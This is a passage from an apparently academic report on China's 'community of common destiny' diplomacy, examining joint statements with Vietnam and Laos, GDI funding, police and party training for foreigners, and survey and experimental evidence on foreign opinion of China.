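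Hanoi limited the concession through its choice of words. Vietnamese has a direct equivalent of *mingyun*, *vận mệnh*, which comes from the same Chinese characters. The Vietnamese version of the joint statement, published by Vietnam News Agency (2023), instead uses *Cộng đồng Chia sẻ Tương lai*, a "community sharing a future". The literal term does appear in Vietnamese writing about China's policy. *Chính sách xây dựng Cộng đồng chung vận mệnh* (2025), an article in the digital library of Vietnam's National Assembly, uses *chung vận mệnh*, "common destiny", when it discusses China's policy towards Southeast Asia, which it says gives China a more clearly central role.

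Chinese state media denied that there was any difference. Global Times (2023) accused foreign broadcasters of stirring up trouble and pointed out that both countries' news agencies used the same English phrase and that the Chinese wording matched too. A diplomat in Hanoi, however, told Guarascio and Vu that there was "One declaration, many translations." The English and Chinese wordings do match, but the difference is in the Vietnamese.

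The body of the statement, which Vietnam News Agency (2023) also published in English, contains further qualifications. Vietnam will join GDI projects "in line with Vietnam's capacity, conditions and demand". The two sides will "study" suitable cooperation on the GSI. Vietnam backs China's application to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, provided China meets the agreement's standards. A separate section on disputes at sea cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the tribunal relied on when it ruled against China in 2016.

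By April 2026 some of this caution had gone. In Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam, China issue joint statement on deepening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperative Partnership*, Vietnam supports the peaceful development of relations across the Taiwan Strait and China's "cause of national unification", which it had not supported in the 2023 text. It also agrees to promote cooperation under all four global initiatives, and the agency's account no longer includes the promise merely to study the GSI. The two police ministries are to work more closely against "colour revolutions", the Party's term for popular uprisings that it blames on foreign powers.

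Hanoi got the translation it wanted but still moved towards Beijing on substance. Peng describes its policy as "selective acceptance": Vietnam cooperates freely on trade and cultural exchange, holds firm on territory and diplomatic independence, and builds up relations with the United States, Japan, Russia and India as insurance. The 2026 statement fits this policy because Vietnam gave way on Taiwan, where it has little at stake, and conceded nothing on its own maritime claims. The cooperation against uprisings serves the Vietnamese party's interests as much as China's. But if support for unification becomes the starting point for the next statement, Vietnam will find it hard to withdraw that support.

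Southeast Asian states have conceded less when negotiating together. In a joint statement with China, the regional association ASEAN (2024), which then had ten members, went no further than "noting" that China was implementing the GSI in the region. A later ASEAN–China plan of action on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges "China's vision" of a closer community, attributing the vision to China rather than to both sides. ASEAN works by consensus, so Cambodia and Laos can't commit the others. Similarly, at the UN, Beijing accepted weaker language whenever a single objection could block the text.

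### Do the clauses bind?

None of the texts in the table is a treaty with penalties for breaking it. They are worded as political declarations, in which the parties "stand ready" to cooperate, "support" one another and "encourage" their companies. The Vietnamese statement provides for "friendly consultations" if problems arise. The central document for Laos, the 2024–2028 action plan, is an agreement between ruling parties rather than governments. Xi and the Lao president, Thongloun Sisoulith, signed it in October 2023 as party leaders, according to Xinhua (2023).

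A declaration can still change what officials do. Vietnam and China told their ministries to name the units responsible for each task, draw up detailed plans and report to a joint steering committee, which reports to the top leaders, so an official in Hanoi who ignored the statement would have to explain why. However, the committee is older than the bilateral community and would probably have handled railways and border crossings without the "community" label.

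Loan contracts bind governments more strongly than joint declarations, which cannot impose a financial penalty. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese lenders and 24 governments. The China Development Bank contracts in the sample treat a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default, which allows the bank to demand early repayment. A government with such a loan would therefore risk a large early repayment if it switched recognition to Taiwan.

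Laos shows how far this dependence can go. It owes China about half of its external public debt, has had to postpone payments, and has let a Chinese state company take control of its high-voltage grid operator. A Lao government would find it very hard to oppose Beijing on a core interest, which is close to what we would expect if the Sinocentric reading were right. But the railway is the largest source of Laos's obligations to China, and its construction began in 2016, before the two ruling parties signed their first action plan on the community in 2019. Debt and geography explain Lao deference better than the slogan does.

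### What a refusal costs

India has refused more of this vocabulary than any other large developing country. It stayed out of the Belt and Road and hasn't joined the group of governments that supports the GDI at the UN. China has put pressure on India, for example in the border clash of 2020 and again in 2025, when Indian companies had trouble getting Chinese fertilizer, tunnelling machines and rare-earth magnets.

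We could blame these losses on India's refusal if pressure had risen when India rejected the slogan or fallen when it accepted it, but neither happened. The border dispute is decades older than the slogan, and the magnet shortage came from controls that China applied to many countries during its trade war with Washington. In August 2025 Beijing told New Delhi that it would ease the restrictions, because the two governments were repairing relations. India's view of the slogan had not changed. India has also remained the largest borrower from the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which would be an obvious place for China to penalize a refusal.

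Vietnam's eight years of hesitation support the same conclusion. By Vietnamese figures, trade with China rose from about $66 billion in 2015 to $175 billion in 2022, while Hanoi still declined to use the phrase. Accepting the phrase brought no obvious protection either. In September 2024, nine months after the joint statement, men from Chinese vessels beat Vietnamese fishermen near the Paracel Islands and injured ten of them.

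China has responded more harshly to refusals on Taiwan. Eswatini, the one African state that recognizes Taipei, had no seat at the 2024 summit. In June 2025 China announced that it would drop tariffs on goods from all 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, which leaves out only Eswatini. Lithuania is a cleaner comparison because it defied Beijing twice in one year. In May 2021 it left a forum that China had set up with central and eastern European countries, and Beijing complained. In November it let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese", and within weeks Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs. Estonia and Latvia left the forum in 2022 and suffered nothing comparable.

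This pattern fits selective revision best. A Sinocentric order would also punish defiance on core interests, so the cases don't rule it out. But they are evidence against the claim that Beijing already demands that other governments accept its language as a sign of submission. A poor country might lose a few small projects by staying out of the GDI, but this would be hard to detect because there would be no public record of a grant that was never offered.

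### What it takes to count as a supporter

Beijing often cites the number of endorsements as proof that the world shares its vision. Cheng (2026), a commentator for CGTN, repeats the June 2026 white paper's claim that nearly 160 countries and international organizations support the GGI. The GGI's Group of Friends at the UN has grown from nearly 40 countries at its launch in December 2025 to more than 60. Officials claim that more than 100 countries and organizations support the GDI and that over 80 countries belong to its Group of Friends, which dates from January 2022.

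The larger totals include organizations as well as countries, so they can't be read as a share of the UN's 193 members. "Support" can also mean very little. A sentence of praise in a meeting record seems to be enough, and a government can offer one without consulting its parliament or finance ministry. Vietnam counts as a supporter of the GSI because of a text in which it promised to study the matter.

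Joining a Group of Friends is a slightly bigger step. These groups are informal caucuses of UN delegations that meet, issue statements and sometimes coordinate before a vote. Members don't sign a treaty or pay dues. Even so, the GGI's group has fewer than half as many members as the number of supporters claimed for the initiative.

The GGI collected more endorsements in nine months than the GDI did in several years, even though the GDI comes with projects. The GGI's timing may have helped, since it appeared while Washington was cutting its UN contributions and leaving UN bodies. Its principles are also so abstract that hardly any government would oppose them, which is the advantage Wang Jisi saw in such proposals. Beijing has had narrower support in UN votes on the slogan itself.

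The groups may matter more in future. A caucus of 60 governments gives Chinese diplomats a ready list of co-sponsors, and Cheng reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used a meeting of the GGI's group in May 2026 to propose reforms in nine areas. If members start to vote together on UN budgets or appointments, endorsement will involve a commitment and have a practical use.

### The GDI's fund and its projects

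The GDI has the clearest budget of the initiatives, but China promised most of the money before Xi announced the GDI. In 2015 Xi promised $2 billion for a South-South Cooperation Assistance Fund, and China added $1 billion in 2017. In June 2022 Xi renamed it the Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund and promised another $1 billion. The GDI therefore accounts for at most $1 billion of the $4 billion total.

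The project list, which began with 50 projects in 2022, has grown much faster. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a meeting in New York that China had mobilized more than $23 billion for developing countries over four years and launched more than 1,800 projects. That is an average of about $13 million per project, enough for a clinic, an agricultural centre or a series of training courses, but not for a railway. The total is almost six times the fund, so most of the money must come from other Chinese budgets, banks or partners. The project count also appears to include both finished and ongoing projects.

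It is unknown how many of the 1,800 projects China would have carried out anyway, but the 2024 African declaration shows how officials can enlarge an initiative by listing existing work under its heading. The chapter on the GDI includes industrial and agricultural plans that China had offered Africa in 2023, as well as existing centres for environmental and geological research. The chapter on the GSI includes "Silencing the Guns", a campaign that the African Union began in 2013, eight years before Xi announced the first of the four initiatives.

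Partner governments can also omit a label. Guarascio and Vu report that a metro line in Hanoi is the only project in Vietnam that has received Belt and Road loans, and that Vietnam doesn't call it a Belt and Road project because anti-Chinese feeling makes the name a liability. Counts of labelled projects can therefore be too high or too low, although Beijing has far more reason to add labels than its partners have to omit them.

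The GDI has still produced some activity that would not exist without it, though the amount is modest for the world's second-largest economy. The extra $1 billion is a real addition if China spends it, and a permanent list gives Chinese agencies a reason to propose small projects that can be finished quickly.

### Can China lead without paying?

Meanwhile, the large loans that made the Belt and Road famous have dwindled. Researchers at Boston University estimate that Chinese lenders promised African borrowers more than $28 billion in 2016 and about $2 billion in 2024. China's foreign aid budget has stayed at around 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) a year. The United States gave more than $60 billion a year before it dismantled its aid agency in 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out most low-interest loans, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

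In 2024, Xi promised Africa 360 billion yuan, about $50 billion. Of this, 210 billion yuan was credit, at least 70 billion was investment expected from Chinese companies, and 80 billion was assistance "of various types". The total was larger than the $40 billion China promised in 2021 but smaller than the $60 billion it promised in both 2015 and 2018. Pakistan, whose community with China is one of the oldest, waited years for Chinese finance to rebuild its main railway line, and in 2025 turned to the Asian Development Bank for the southern section.

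Hass concludes that China has an ambition but no plan for realizing it. He argues that the United States earned its leadership after 1945 by rebuilding Europe, financing institutions and protecting shipping, whereas Beijing has shown little interest in replacing even the aid that Washington has withdrawn. He finds that China's political gains have in turn been limited. China has probably gained influence in Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia since Trump's return, but it has lost ground in Latin America, and Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have stayed close to Washington. Gulf states see China as a business partner that wouldn't protect them. Yu Jie, writing for Chatham House, also doubts that other countries will follow a leader who makes few tangible commitments.

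Yu also supplies the best reply to this argument. It may be a mistake to judge China's effort by what the Marshall Plan cost, because China isn't offering a second one. If Beijing wants to change what governments mean by sovereignty or human rights, it needs diplomats, conferences and patience, which don't require much money. It doesn't need to station troops abroad for this, because governments already have reason to agree that nobody should investigate their prisons.

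China can also gain leverage from trade without giving anything away. A country that sells most of its copper or soybeans to China, or buys its solar panels and telephone networks there, has reason to avoid a quarrel. Hass accepts this part of the reply and describes trade dependence as a way to press governments to accommodate Beijing, backed by tools such as export controls. Chinese companies have kept expanding while the state banks have withdrawn. Their construction contracts and investments in Belt and Road countries exceeded $120 billion in the first half of 2025, a record for any half-year, according to one estimate from Griffith University in Australia and a research centre in Shanghai.

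But trade creates opponents too. China's surplus in goods reached about $1.2 trillion in 2025, and Hass reports that its exports are destroying industries in poor countries as well as rich ones. Xi has promised to import more than $8 trillion from developing countries by 2030. Counted from 2024, that averages well over $1 trillion a year, which may be little more than China already buys from them. Governments that lose factories to Chinese competition are likely to raise tariffs, even if they have signed agreements about a shared future.

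The African record supports the reply over Hass's argument, at least on Taiwan. Chinese lending to Africa fell by more than 90% between 2016 and 2024, yet 53 African governments still endorsed "all efforts" at reunification in 2024. Old debts and hopes of new trade may explain part of this, but the governments also gave up almost nothing by endorsing it, since few African states have much to do with Taiwan. The endorsement would have serious consequences for them if China attacked the island and Western governments asked them to join sanctions. They could then cite the declaration as a reason to refuse, and Beijing would learn how much support it can get without paying for it.

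## Evidence from police, party and media training for foreigners

China's agreements with Laos, Cambodia and Pakistan all promise cooperation on security, which in practice mostly means police work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the Chinese police, trains thousands of foreign officers a year. The Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, helps run a school for African politicians, and state media train foreign journalists. These courses cost far less than railways, but many of the people who attend them help keep their governments in power.

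### Police diplomacy before and after the GSI

*A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a study for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses official announcements and press reports to count meetings between the leaders of China's internal security agencies and their foreign counterparts. The agencies are the police ministry, the Ministry of State Security and the Party commission that supervises the police, prosecutors and courts. The study found 321 interactions at 227 events over about three years from 2022, including 201 bilateral meetings with officials from 69 countries. Southeast Asia accounted for 27% of the bilateral contacts, and Africa came second. In 2023 the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, met senior foreign officials at least 40 times, while the Chinese armed forces made or hosted about 25 senior-level visits.

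Greitens and colleagues conclude that the GSI is more than "old wine in new bottles". They argue that Beijing is building new security institutions around police forces, mostly where Western-led institutions are weak. They link this to Xi's 2014 "comprehensive national security concept", which puts protecting Party rule first, and argue that China is now spreading the idea that a regime's own security is part of international security. *A New World Police* (Umarov 2026), also for Carnegie, similarly describes China as avoiding military alliances and helping governments keep order at home.

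But the count can't show that the GSI caused this activity. It begins in 2022, just before China reopened after the pandemic, so meetings would have risen anyway. Other evidence puts the start much earlier. Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026) found at least 205 police and security agreements with as many as 74 countries since 2006. The Washington Examiner's *How China has expanded its use of police power abroad* reports that by 2019 the leadership was already asking for "foreign police training with Chinese characteristics".

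The number of trainees hasn't clearly grown either. In 2017 Xi told Interpol that China would train 20,000 officers from developing countries within five years, or 4,000 a year. China trained 2,700 in the year before September 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Lianyungang Conference and Beijing’s Attempts to Reshape Global Security* (2024), and over 3,000 in the eleven months to the end of August 2026, according to Legal Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The pandemic closed China's borders for much of the five years, so it may not have kept the 2017 promise, but its ambition was at least as large before the GSI as after it.

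The GSI seems to have made China's police cooperation with other countries more organized. China began regular ministerial talks on policing with Pacific island states in November 2022, and with Central Asia and East Africa in September 2024. It also revived a police forum that had nearly lapsed.

### The forum in Lianyungang

The forum began in 2015 as a meeting of twelve Eurasian countries about protecting a Belt and Road rail corridor that ends at Lianyungang, a port in eastern China. By 2018 it had attracted as many as thirty countries, but the ministry held no meeting in 2019 or 2021. After Xi announced the GSI, the ministry relaunched it as the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum and handed the job of organizing it to a nominally non-governmental body, the China Association for Friendship. Greitens and colleagues note that some researchers consider this body a front for the ministry's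 intelligence work.

The official attendance figures are inconsistent. Xinhua's *2025 Conference of Global Public Security Cooperation Forum opens in east China* (2025) reported nearly 2,000 participants from 120 countries, regions and international organizations. A week earlier, Wang's *Global Public Security Cooperation Forum to be held in Lianyungang* (2025) had announced more than 800 people from 176 countries and regions, as well as 14 organizations. The two reports may count different groups, such as everyone present and foreign guests only. For 2026 the organizers invited more than 2,100 people, about as many as they said had come in 2024.

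Much of the forum's value to Beijing lies in the meetings around it. In 2024 the ministry's leaders held 49 high-level meetings on the sidelines, close to 40% of all the interactions that Greitens and colleagues recorded for that year. The forum also includes smaller sessions on subjects such as drugs, migration and cybersecurity, and a trade fair where Chinese companies show police equipment, including AI systems. According to *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会凝聚治理合力* (Li and Zhu, 2026), the organizers planned to publish a *Global Public Security Index* report at the 2026 forum. Depending on its criteria, such an index could give a heavily policed country a high safety score without taking into account how the police treat its citizens.

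The 2026 meeting also produced an international alliance against telephone and online fraud. Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026) reports that 46 countries, including Vietnam, Cambodia, Kenya and Russia, founded it on 10 September, with 34 more as observers. Joining such a body commits a government to more than praising the GGI in a communiqué does. The alliance also deals with a real problem, because criminal gangs in Southeast Asia have defrauded people around the world from guarded compounds, often using trafficked workers. Legal Daily reports that in 2026 Chinese police worked with American and Emirati police for the first time, closing nine scam centres and arresting 276 suspects.

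Wang Xiaohong's talks in Lianyungang on the eve of the alliance's founding were more political. He told Vietnam's police minister that the two countries should protect "political security" together, as Dong and Zhu (2026) report in *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞*. In Chinese official usage, the term means above all the security of Party rule. He promised Myanmar's interior minister firm support for the country's internal stability, five years after its army overthrew an elected government. Papua New Guinea's police minister used his meeting to reaffirm the one-China principle, which China considers a core interest.

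### What the courses teach

Beijing describes most of its police training for foreigners as practical. Legal Daily lists more than 150 courses in a year, on subjects including criminal investigation, drugs, terrorism, fraud and cybersecurity. In Global Times' *Foreign officials highlight China’s growing role in global public security cooperation* (2026), Francisco Díaz, a head of Nicaragua's police, told reporters that his officers learn about crime prevention, money laundering and drug trafficking. The Strauss Center's *China’s Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (2026) reports that China's police agreements also emphasize crime, narcotics and terrorism.

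Course titles are limited evidence of what the courses teach. In China, "counterterrorism" has included the mass detention of Uyghurs as well as the prevention of bombings. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department, says that the 21 Chinese police academies open to Africans teach technical subjects within the context of China's political system.

Niva Yau found the best evidence on how this mixing works, although it concerns civilian officials rather than police. For the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024), she obtained 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce. They describe 795 courses that the ministry offered in 2021 and 2022, probably all online because of the pandemic, to 21,123 people. About a third of the trainees were African, according to the Africa Center. Yau sorted the courses into six groups of her own:

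| Yau's category | Share of courses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly authoritarian** | 25% | State control of the media, information and the population |
| **Potentially authoritarian** | 10% | Technologies that could also serve surveillance |
| **Infrastructure and resources** | 22% | Mining, copper processing, renewable energy |
| **Security access** | 5% | Satellite imagery, aviation emergencies |
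| **Information access** | 2% | Chinese culture and language |
| **Others** | 35% | Pest control, soybeans, preschools |

Yau then looked for political content in the courses outside the first two groups and found it even in those on beekeeping and bamboo forestry. These courses open with the reforms and guiding principles from the Party's latest plenary meetings. A seminar on port management for central and eastern European countries had fifteen topics. Most were about ports, but at least two or three covered subjects such as China's reforms, poverty reduction and handling of COVID-19, and credited China's successes to its political system.

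Yau concludes that China has turned a programme of technical aid into a way to promote autocracy. Her evidence is strong on what the courses were supposed to contain, but weaker on how they have changed, because the files cover only two years. She had outlines and lists of lecturers, but not the lectures themselves. One lecturer on the ports course had argued elsewhere that multi-party politics would break China apart, but we don't know whether he told the port managers this. Any government that pays for foreigners' training is likely to present its own system favourably. But the quarter of courses in her first group are harder to explain as ordinary national pride, because their subject matter included methods of political control.

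The courses give China useful information even if they persuade nobody. Most required trainees to submit a report beforehand on their country's work in the field and its cooperation with other states, so China learns what other governments' ministries are doing and which officials might be willing to work with it.

The initiatives can't have caused most of this. According to Chinese figures, more than 200,000 people from developing countries received training between 2013 and 2018, before any of the four initiatives existed, and Yau's files end before Xi announced the GCI.

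### Journalists and officials who manage the press

Some media training courses teach officials how the Chinese state manages the press and the internet, while others bring journalists to China in the hope that they will report on it more favourably. A researcher interviewed by Good Authority, an American political science website, says that media organizations such as Xinhua provide some of the training, and that in 2018 China promised Africa 50,000 training places, open to journalists and scholars as well as officials. Some of the programmes' lectures draw on American business school books, including a handbook on case studies, so not all of their content comes from the Party.

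Courses for officials could damage press freedom more than trips for journalists, because an official can block a website or withdraw a licence, while a journalist who returns from Beijing still has an editor and competitors who can challenge biased coverage. To find out whether the trips change coverage, researchers would need to compare what the same journalists wrote about China before and after them. Even then, the journalists who accept an invitation may have liked China already.

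### Party schools and exchanges between civilizations

The Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School opened in 2022 in Kibaha, near Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. It belongs to the six parties that then governed Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe, all of which led or grew out of their countries' liberation movements. *How China's Communist Party is building political schools, and influence, in Africa* (Nyabiage) reports that the Chinese Communist Party gave US$40 million to build the school, and that Kenya's ruling party has an agreement with the Chinese party for its own leadership school. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022) called the Tanzanian school the first permanent party school in Africa with Chinese Communist Party funding.

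Reporters from Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken visited the school and found that politics took precedence over economics. Teachers from Beijing told African politicians that the ruling party should stand above the government and the courts, and that strict discipline keeps members loyal to its ideology. This is the clearest case of China teaching its political model abroad, because the teachers covered how to structure the state, not just techniques any government could use.

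The African owners also have a say. According to Wurl's policy brief for Megatrends Afrika, based on fieldwork in Tanzania, the six parties formally own and administer the school, but the International Department plays a significant part in its programme. The school is also an exclusive forum for ruling parties, which have their own reasons to meet, since most fought colonial or white-minority rule and all worry about losing elections to younger rivals. China offers them a building and teachers, and gets regular access to the most powerful politicians in southern Africa.

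This work was already under way when the GCI was launched, and the GCI has mostly added conferences and exchanges. In July 2025 the Party's propaganda and international departments invited about 600 guests from some 140 countries and regions to a ministerial meeting in Beijing on dialogue between civilizations. Xi has offered to bring 50,000 young Americans to China over five years, and in 2024 a Chinese academy opened a school of classical studies in Athens. Most of this resembles the cultural diplomacy of France or Britain. But at the 2024 summit with African leaders, Xi invited 1,000 members of African parties to China to exchange experience of governing, as part of his programme for mutual learning among civilizations.

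Xi has said that China will not export its model, and a voluntary course doesn't impose one on the party that sends its members. But the course may affect opposition parties and judges, who have no say in whether the governing party is taught that it stands above the courts.

### Protecting incumbents or meeting requests?

One explanation for this training is that Beijing wants to make the world safe for one-party rule. Governments that can control their opponents are less likely to fall to popular uprisings, which would leave fewer new democracies to criticize China. Xi came close to saying so in 2023, when he urged Central Asian leaders to resist outside attempts to instigate "color revolutions". The Party commission's contacts fit this explanation, since its head mostly meets officials from ideologically aligned countries and handles relations with Russia's security services.

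Much of the record fits ordinary police assistance just as well. The police ministry talks to a wider range of governments than the commission does, and in these years the United States was among its most frequent partners, largely because of fentanyl. Brazil, a democracy, sends officers to China for specialized training. Many poor countries have badly equipped police and ask for help wherever they can get it. China also needs foreign police to protect its workers in places like Pakistan and Myanmar. Training foreign police isn't unusual for a great power either. During the Cold War the United States trained the police of friendly dictatorships, until Congress ended most of that programme in 1974 because of abuses.

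The choice of parties may also have a more practical explanation. Since the 1990s the Chinese party has preferred to work with ruling parties over opposition ones, and with countries that matter to China's economy. *Pragmatic, Strategic and Wide-Reaching* (Hackenesch and Bader 2024) finds close ties with the main ruling parties in southern Africa and in some countries of East Africa. This pattern fits a party that wants contracts and votes at the UN, which would deal with whoever governs and move on to the next government after an election. If spreading its ideology were most important, the party would also support like-minded groups out of power, as Mao's China did.

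Both explanations are probably right, for different parts of the activity. Beijing doesn't need to convert anyone to Leninism to be safer, because it benefits whenever a friendly government survives. Selective revision therefore fits the evidence best. China is building a form of security cooperation that puts the stability of governments first, with little regard for how they treat their citizens. It is doing this alongside Interpol and the UN, whose officials attended the Lianyungang forum. The branding reading is right about the number of trainees but can't easily explain a 46-country alliance. The Sinocentric reading would gain support if China withdrew training from governments that disagreed with it on other matters.

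### What hosts do afterwards

Greitens and colleagues measure meetings but not what police do after them, and Yau explicitly leaves the courses' effects to later research. The praise in Global Times comes from guests of the forum. That leaves the behaviour of host governments as evidence, and it suggests that they stay in control of the relationship.

Fiji has had a police agreement with China since 2011. In 2022 it helped lead the resistance when ten island states rejected a broader Chinese pact that included police training. After that year's election, its new prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, suspended police cooperation with China, saying the two countries' justice systems were too different. In 2024 his government reviewed the agreement and kept it, but stopped Chinese officers from working inside the Fijian force. That September, Fiji co-chaired China's police dialogue with the Pacific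 islands. Pacific leaders also endorsed an Australian-funded regional policing programme in 2024, so their police can take training from both China and Australia.

Nicaragua is a harder case because its government is a dictatorship that welcomes Chinese instructors. But its police and their armed allies didn't need China to teach them repression. They crushed mass protests in 2018, killing hundreds of people, when Nicaragua still recognized Taiwan. Chinese training and equipment may make them more effective, which would put future protesters in more danger even if the government's aims stayed the same.

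The six parties that own the Tanzanian school have also behaved very differently since it opened. South Africa's African National Congress lost its majority in May 2024, accepted the result and formed a coalition with its main rival. After Mozambique's disputed election that October, security forces shot protesters. Tanzania's authorities kept the main challengers out of the 2025 election, and security forces killed protesters. The strength of each country's courts and electoral commission explains these differences better than a school that all six parties share, although a slow effect on younger politicians might not be visible after only a few years.

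The most visible result of police cooperation is that host governments hand people over to China. Legal Daily says that in 2026 Cambodia returned more than 10,000 people involved in fraud and gambling, and sent China the alleged head of a major fraud syndicate, Chen Zhi. The United States had already charged Chen in October 2025, so Cambodia was under pressure from both powers. Governments have also handed over people Beijing wants for political reasons. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghurs to China despite objections from the UN and the United States, its treaty ally. It had deported about 100 others in 2015, seven years before the GSI.

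## Evidence from surveys and experiments with foreign publics

Police courses and party schools reach a few thousand officials and politicians a year, but a slogan meant to win prestige has to persuade a much larger audience. If the community of common destiny is mainly diplomatic branding, and the branding works, foreigners who hear Beijing's message should come to think better of China or of the order it proposes. Several experiments have tested Chinese messages on foreign viewers, and large surveys measure opinions of China in dozens of countries.

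### Two videos in 19 countries

Chinese state media can persuade people who watch them. For *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), the political scientists Daniel Mattingly, Trevor Incerti and four colleagues showed people on six continents real videos funded by the Chinese and American governments. Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America’s* puts the sample at 6,276 people, about 330 in each country, including Kenya, Peru, India, Saudi Arabia and Spain. The Chinese videos came from the state broadcaster CGTN, and the American ones came from Voice of America and related networks such as Radio Free Asia.

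*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature films. Participants then said whether they preferred the Chinese or the American political system, which of the two economic models they preferred, and which country they would rather have as world leader.

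Of those who had watched the Chinese videos, 54% preferred China's political system, compared with 16% of those who had watched nature films. The American videos raised support for the American system by just 8 percentage points, and people who saw one video from each country still moved towards China, though by less.

These figures make the change look bigger than it was. Participants answered on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint, so someone could change sides by moving a single step. On average, people went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The American videos also had less room to increase support, because most people already favoured the United States.

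The Chinese videos succeeded by advertising China's performance. Participants rated that performance in areas including economic growth, competent leadership and political stability (The Diplomat, 2024), and the videos improved China's ratings in all three. Videos about the economy worked better than videos about politics, even on the question about political systems. Viewers didn't come to believe that China was a democracy, or that civil liberties were unimportant.

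Many participants knew little about China. In the group that saw only nature films, 43% thought that China had a democratic political system, and 25% thought that all its adults voted for the national leader. The videos were most persuasive in Africa and Latin America and least persuasive in Europe and North America. The study had about 330 participants per country, so the regional differences are more reliable than the result for any one country. The researchers asked their questions right after the videos, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

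### When viewers can scroll away

The 54% figure probably overstates what state television achieves outside an experiment, where nobody has to watch CGTN. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) cites earlier research which found that few people choose to watch Chinese state media, that those who do already like China, and that the people it would persuade most are the least likely to watch.

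Incerti and his co-authors built a copy of the video app TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. A fifth of them had to watch every video, while the rest could skip videos. Some feeds included Chinese state media, some included pro-China influencers (people without a declared tie to the state who post cheerful videos about the country), and others included nothing about China.

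Each extra minute of the influencers' videos raised favourability towards China by 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. The most successful influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state media videos that lowered opinions most criticized the United States or displayed Chinese power, and two of them showed China's Foreign Ministry attacking American policies. Neither kind of video affected how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

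The two studies' findings on state media seem to conflict, but the first study had no American participants. People in Nairobi or Lima may enjoy hearing Beijing criticize Washington, while Americans resent it. The first study also used only CGTN videos, while the second added clips from other accounts, including the Chinese embassy's.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of the slogan or of an initiative's name. To do that, researchers could show two groups the same film about a Chinese-built clinic and tell only one group that the clinic belonged to the GDI. The existing results suggest that the label would add little. Evidence that China is rich and well run is what persuades people, and a film can show this without mentioning a shared future. Foreigners mostly encounter the slogan in official speeches, often alongside complaints about hegemonism that are similar to the material that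 put Americans off. On this evidence, the GDI, with its clinics and farms, should be easier to promote abroad than the GSI or the GGI.

### Trust and distrust in Southeast Asia

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys Southeast Asia's educated elite every year. The latest round, *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 2,008 people in January and February from universities, business, government, the media and other organizations. The institute selects respondents for their education, occupation and knowledge of the region, so they don't represent the general public. It gives each of ASEAN's eleven members equal weight.

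| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| **"How confident are you that China will 'do the right thing'"** for global peace, security, prosperity and governance? | 39.8% confident, 35.2% with little or no confidence, 25.0% no comment |
| **"How confident are you of China as a strategic leader of the Global South?"** | 41.9% confident, 29.0% with little or no confidence, 29.1% no comment |
| **Who inspires most confidence as a leader in upholding the rules-based order and international law?** | ASEAN 23.4%, United States 22.3%, European Union 20.5%, China 13.6% |
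| **"What is your view of this political and strategic power's influence on your country?"** (answers from those who had named China as the region's most influential power) | 33.9% welcome it, 66.1% worry about it |
| **Which rival should ASEAN choose if it were forced to align with one?** | China 52.0%, United States 48.0% |

Trust in China exceeded distrust for the first time since the survey began in 2019. A year earlier, 36.6% had trusted China and 41.2% had distrusted it. Adding Timor-Leste to the regional average in 2026 didn't cause the change, because trust would have been slightly higher without it. Weighting each country equally matters more, because distrust was still ahead in Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, the region's three most populous countries, and the regional lead depends heavily on Laos, Brunei and Cambodia.

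People who trusted China and people who distrusted it both often gave its power as their reason. Nearly half of those who trusted China pointed to its economic resources and its will to lead, and only 22% said it respected international law. Among those who distrusted it, 44% feared it would use its economic and military power against their own country.

None of these questions mentions the slogan or an initiative, so they measure opinion of China as a whole. Laos and Vietnam have both proclaimed a bilateral community with China, yet 61% of Lao respondents trusted China compared with 27% of Vietnamese. If proclaiming a community made a country's elite trust China, we would expect these figures to be closer. Vietnam's maritime dispute with China explains its figure better than anything in the joint statement.

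The question that forces respondents to choose between China and the United States measures trust even less well. In Indonesia, 80% chose China, although only 36% trusted it. The share choosing China in Singapore rose from 47% to 66% in one year, during which Donald Trump's tariffs hit the country's trade-dependent economy. Across the region, respondents named American leadership under Trump as their governments' top geopolitical concern, just ahead of online scams and aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. Only 6% thought that ASEAN had to choose a side. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options* concludes that the region is uneasy about both powers, in different ways.

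### China's gain and America's loss

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found a similar shift among ordinary people in much of the world. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In 25 countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The United States was ahead in six: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea.

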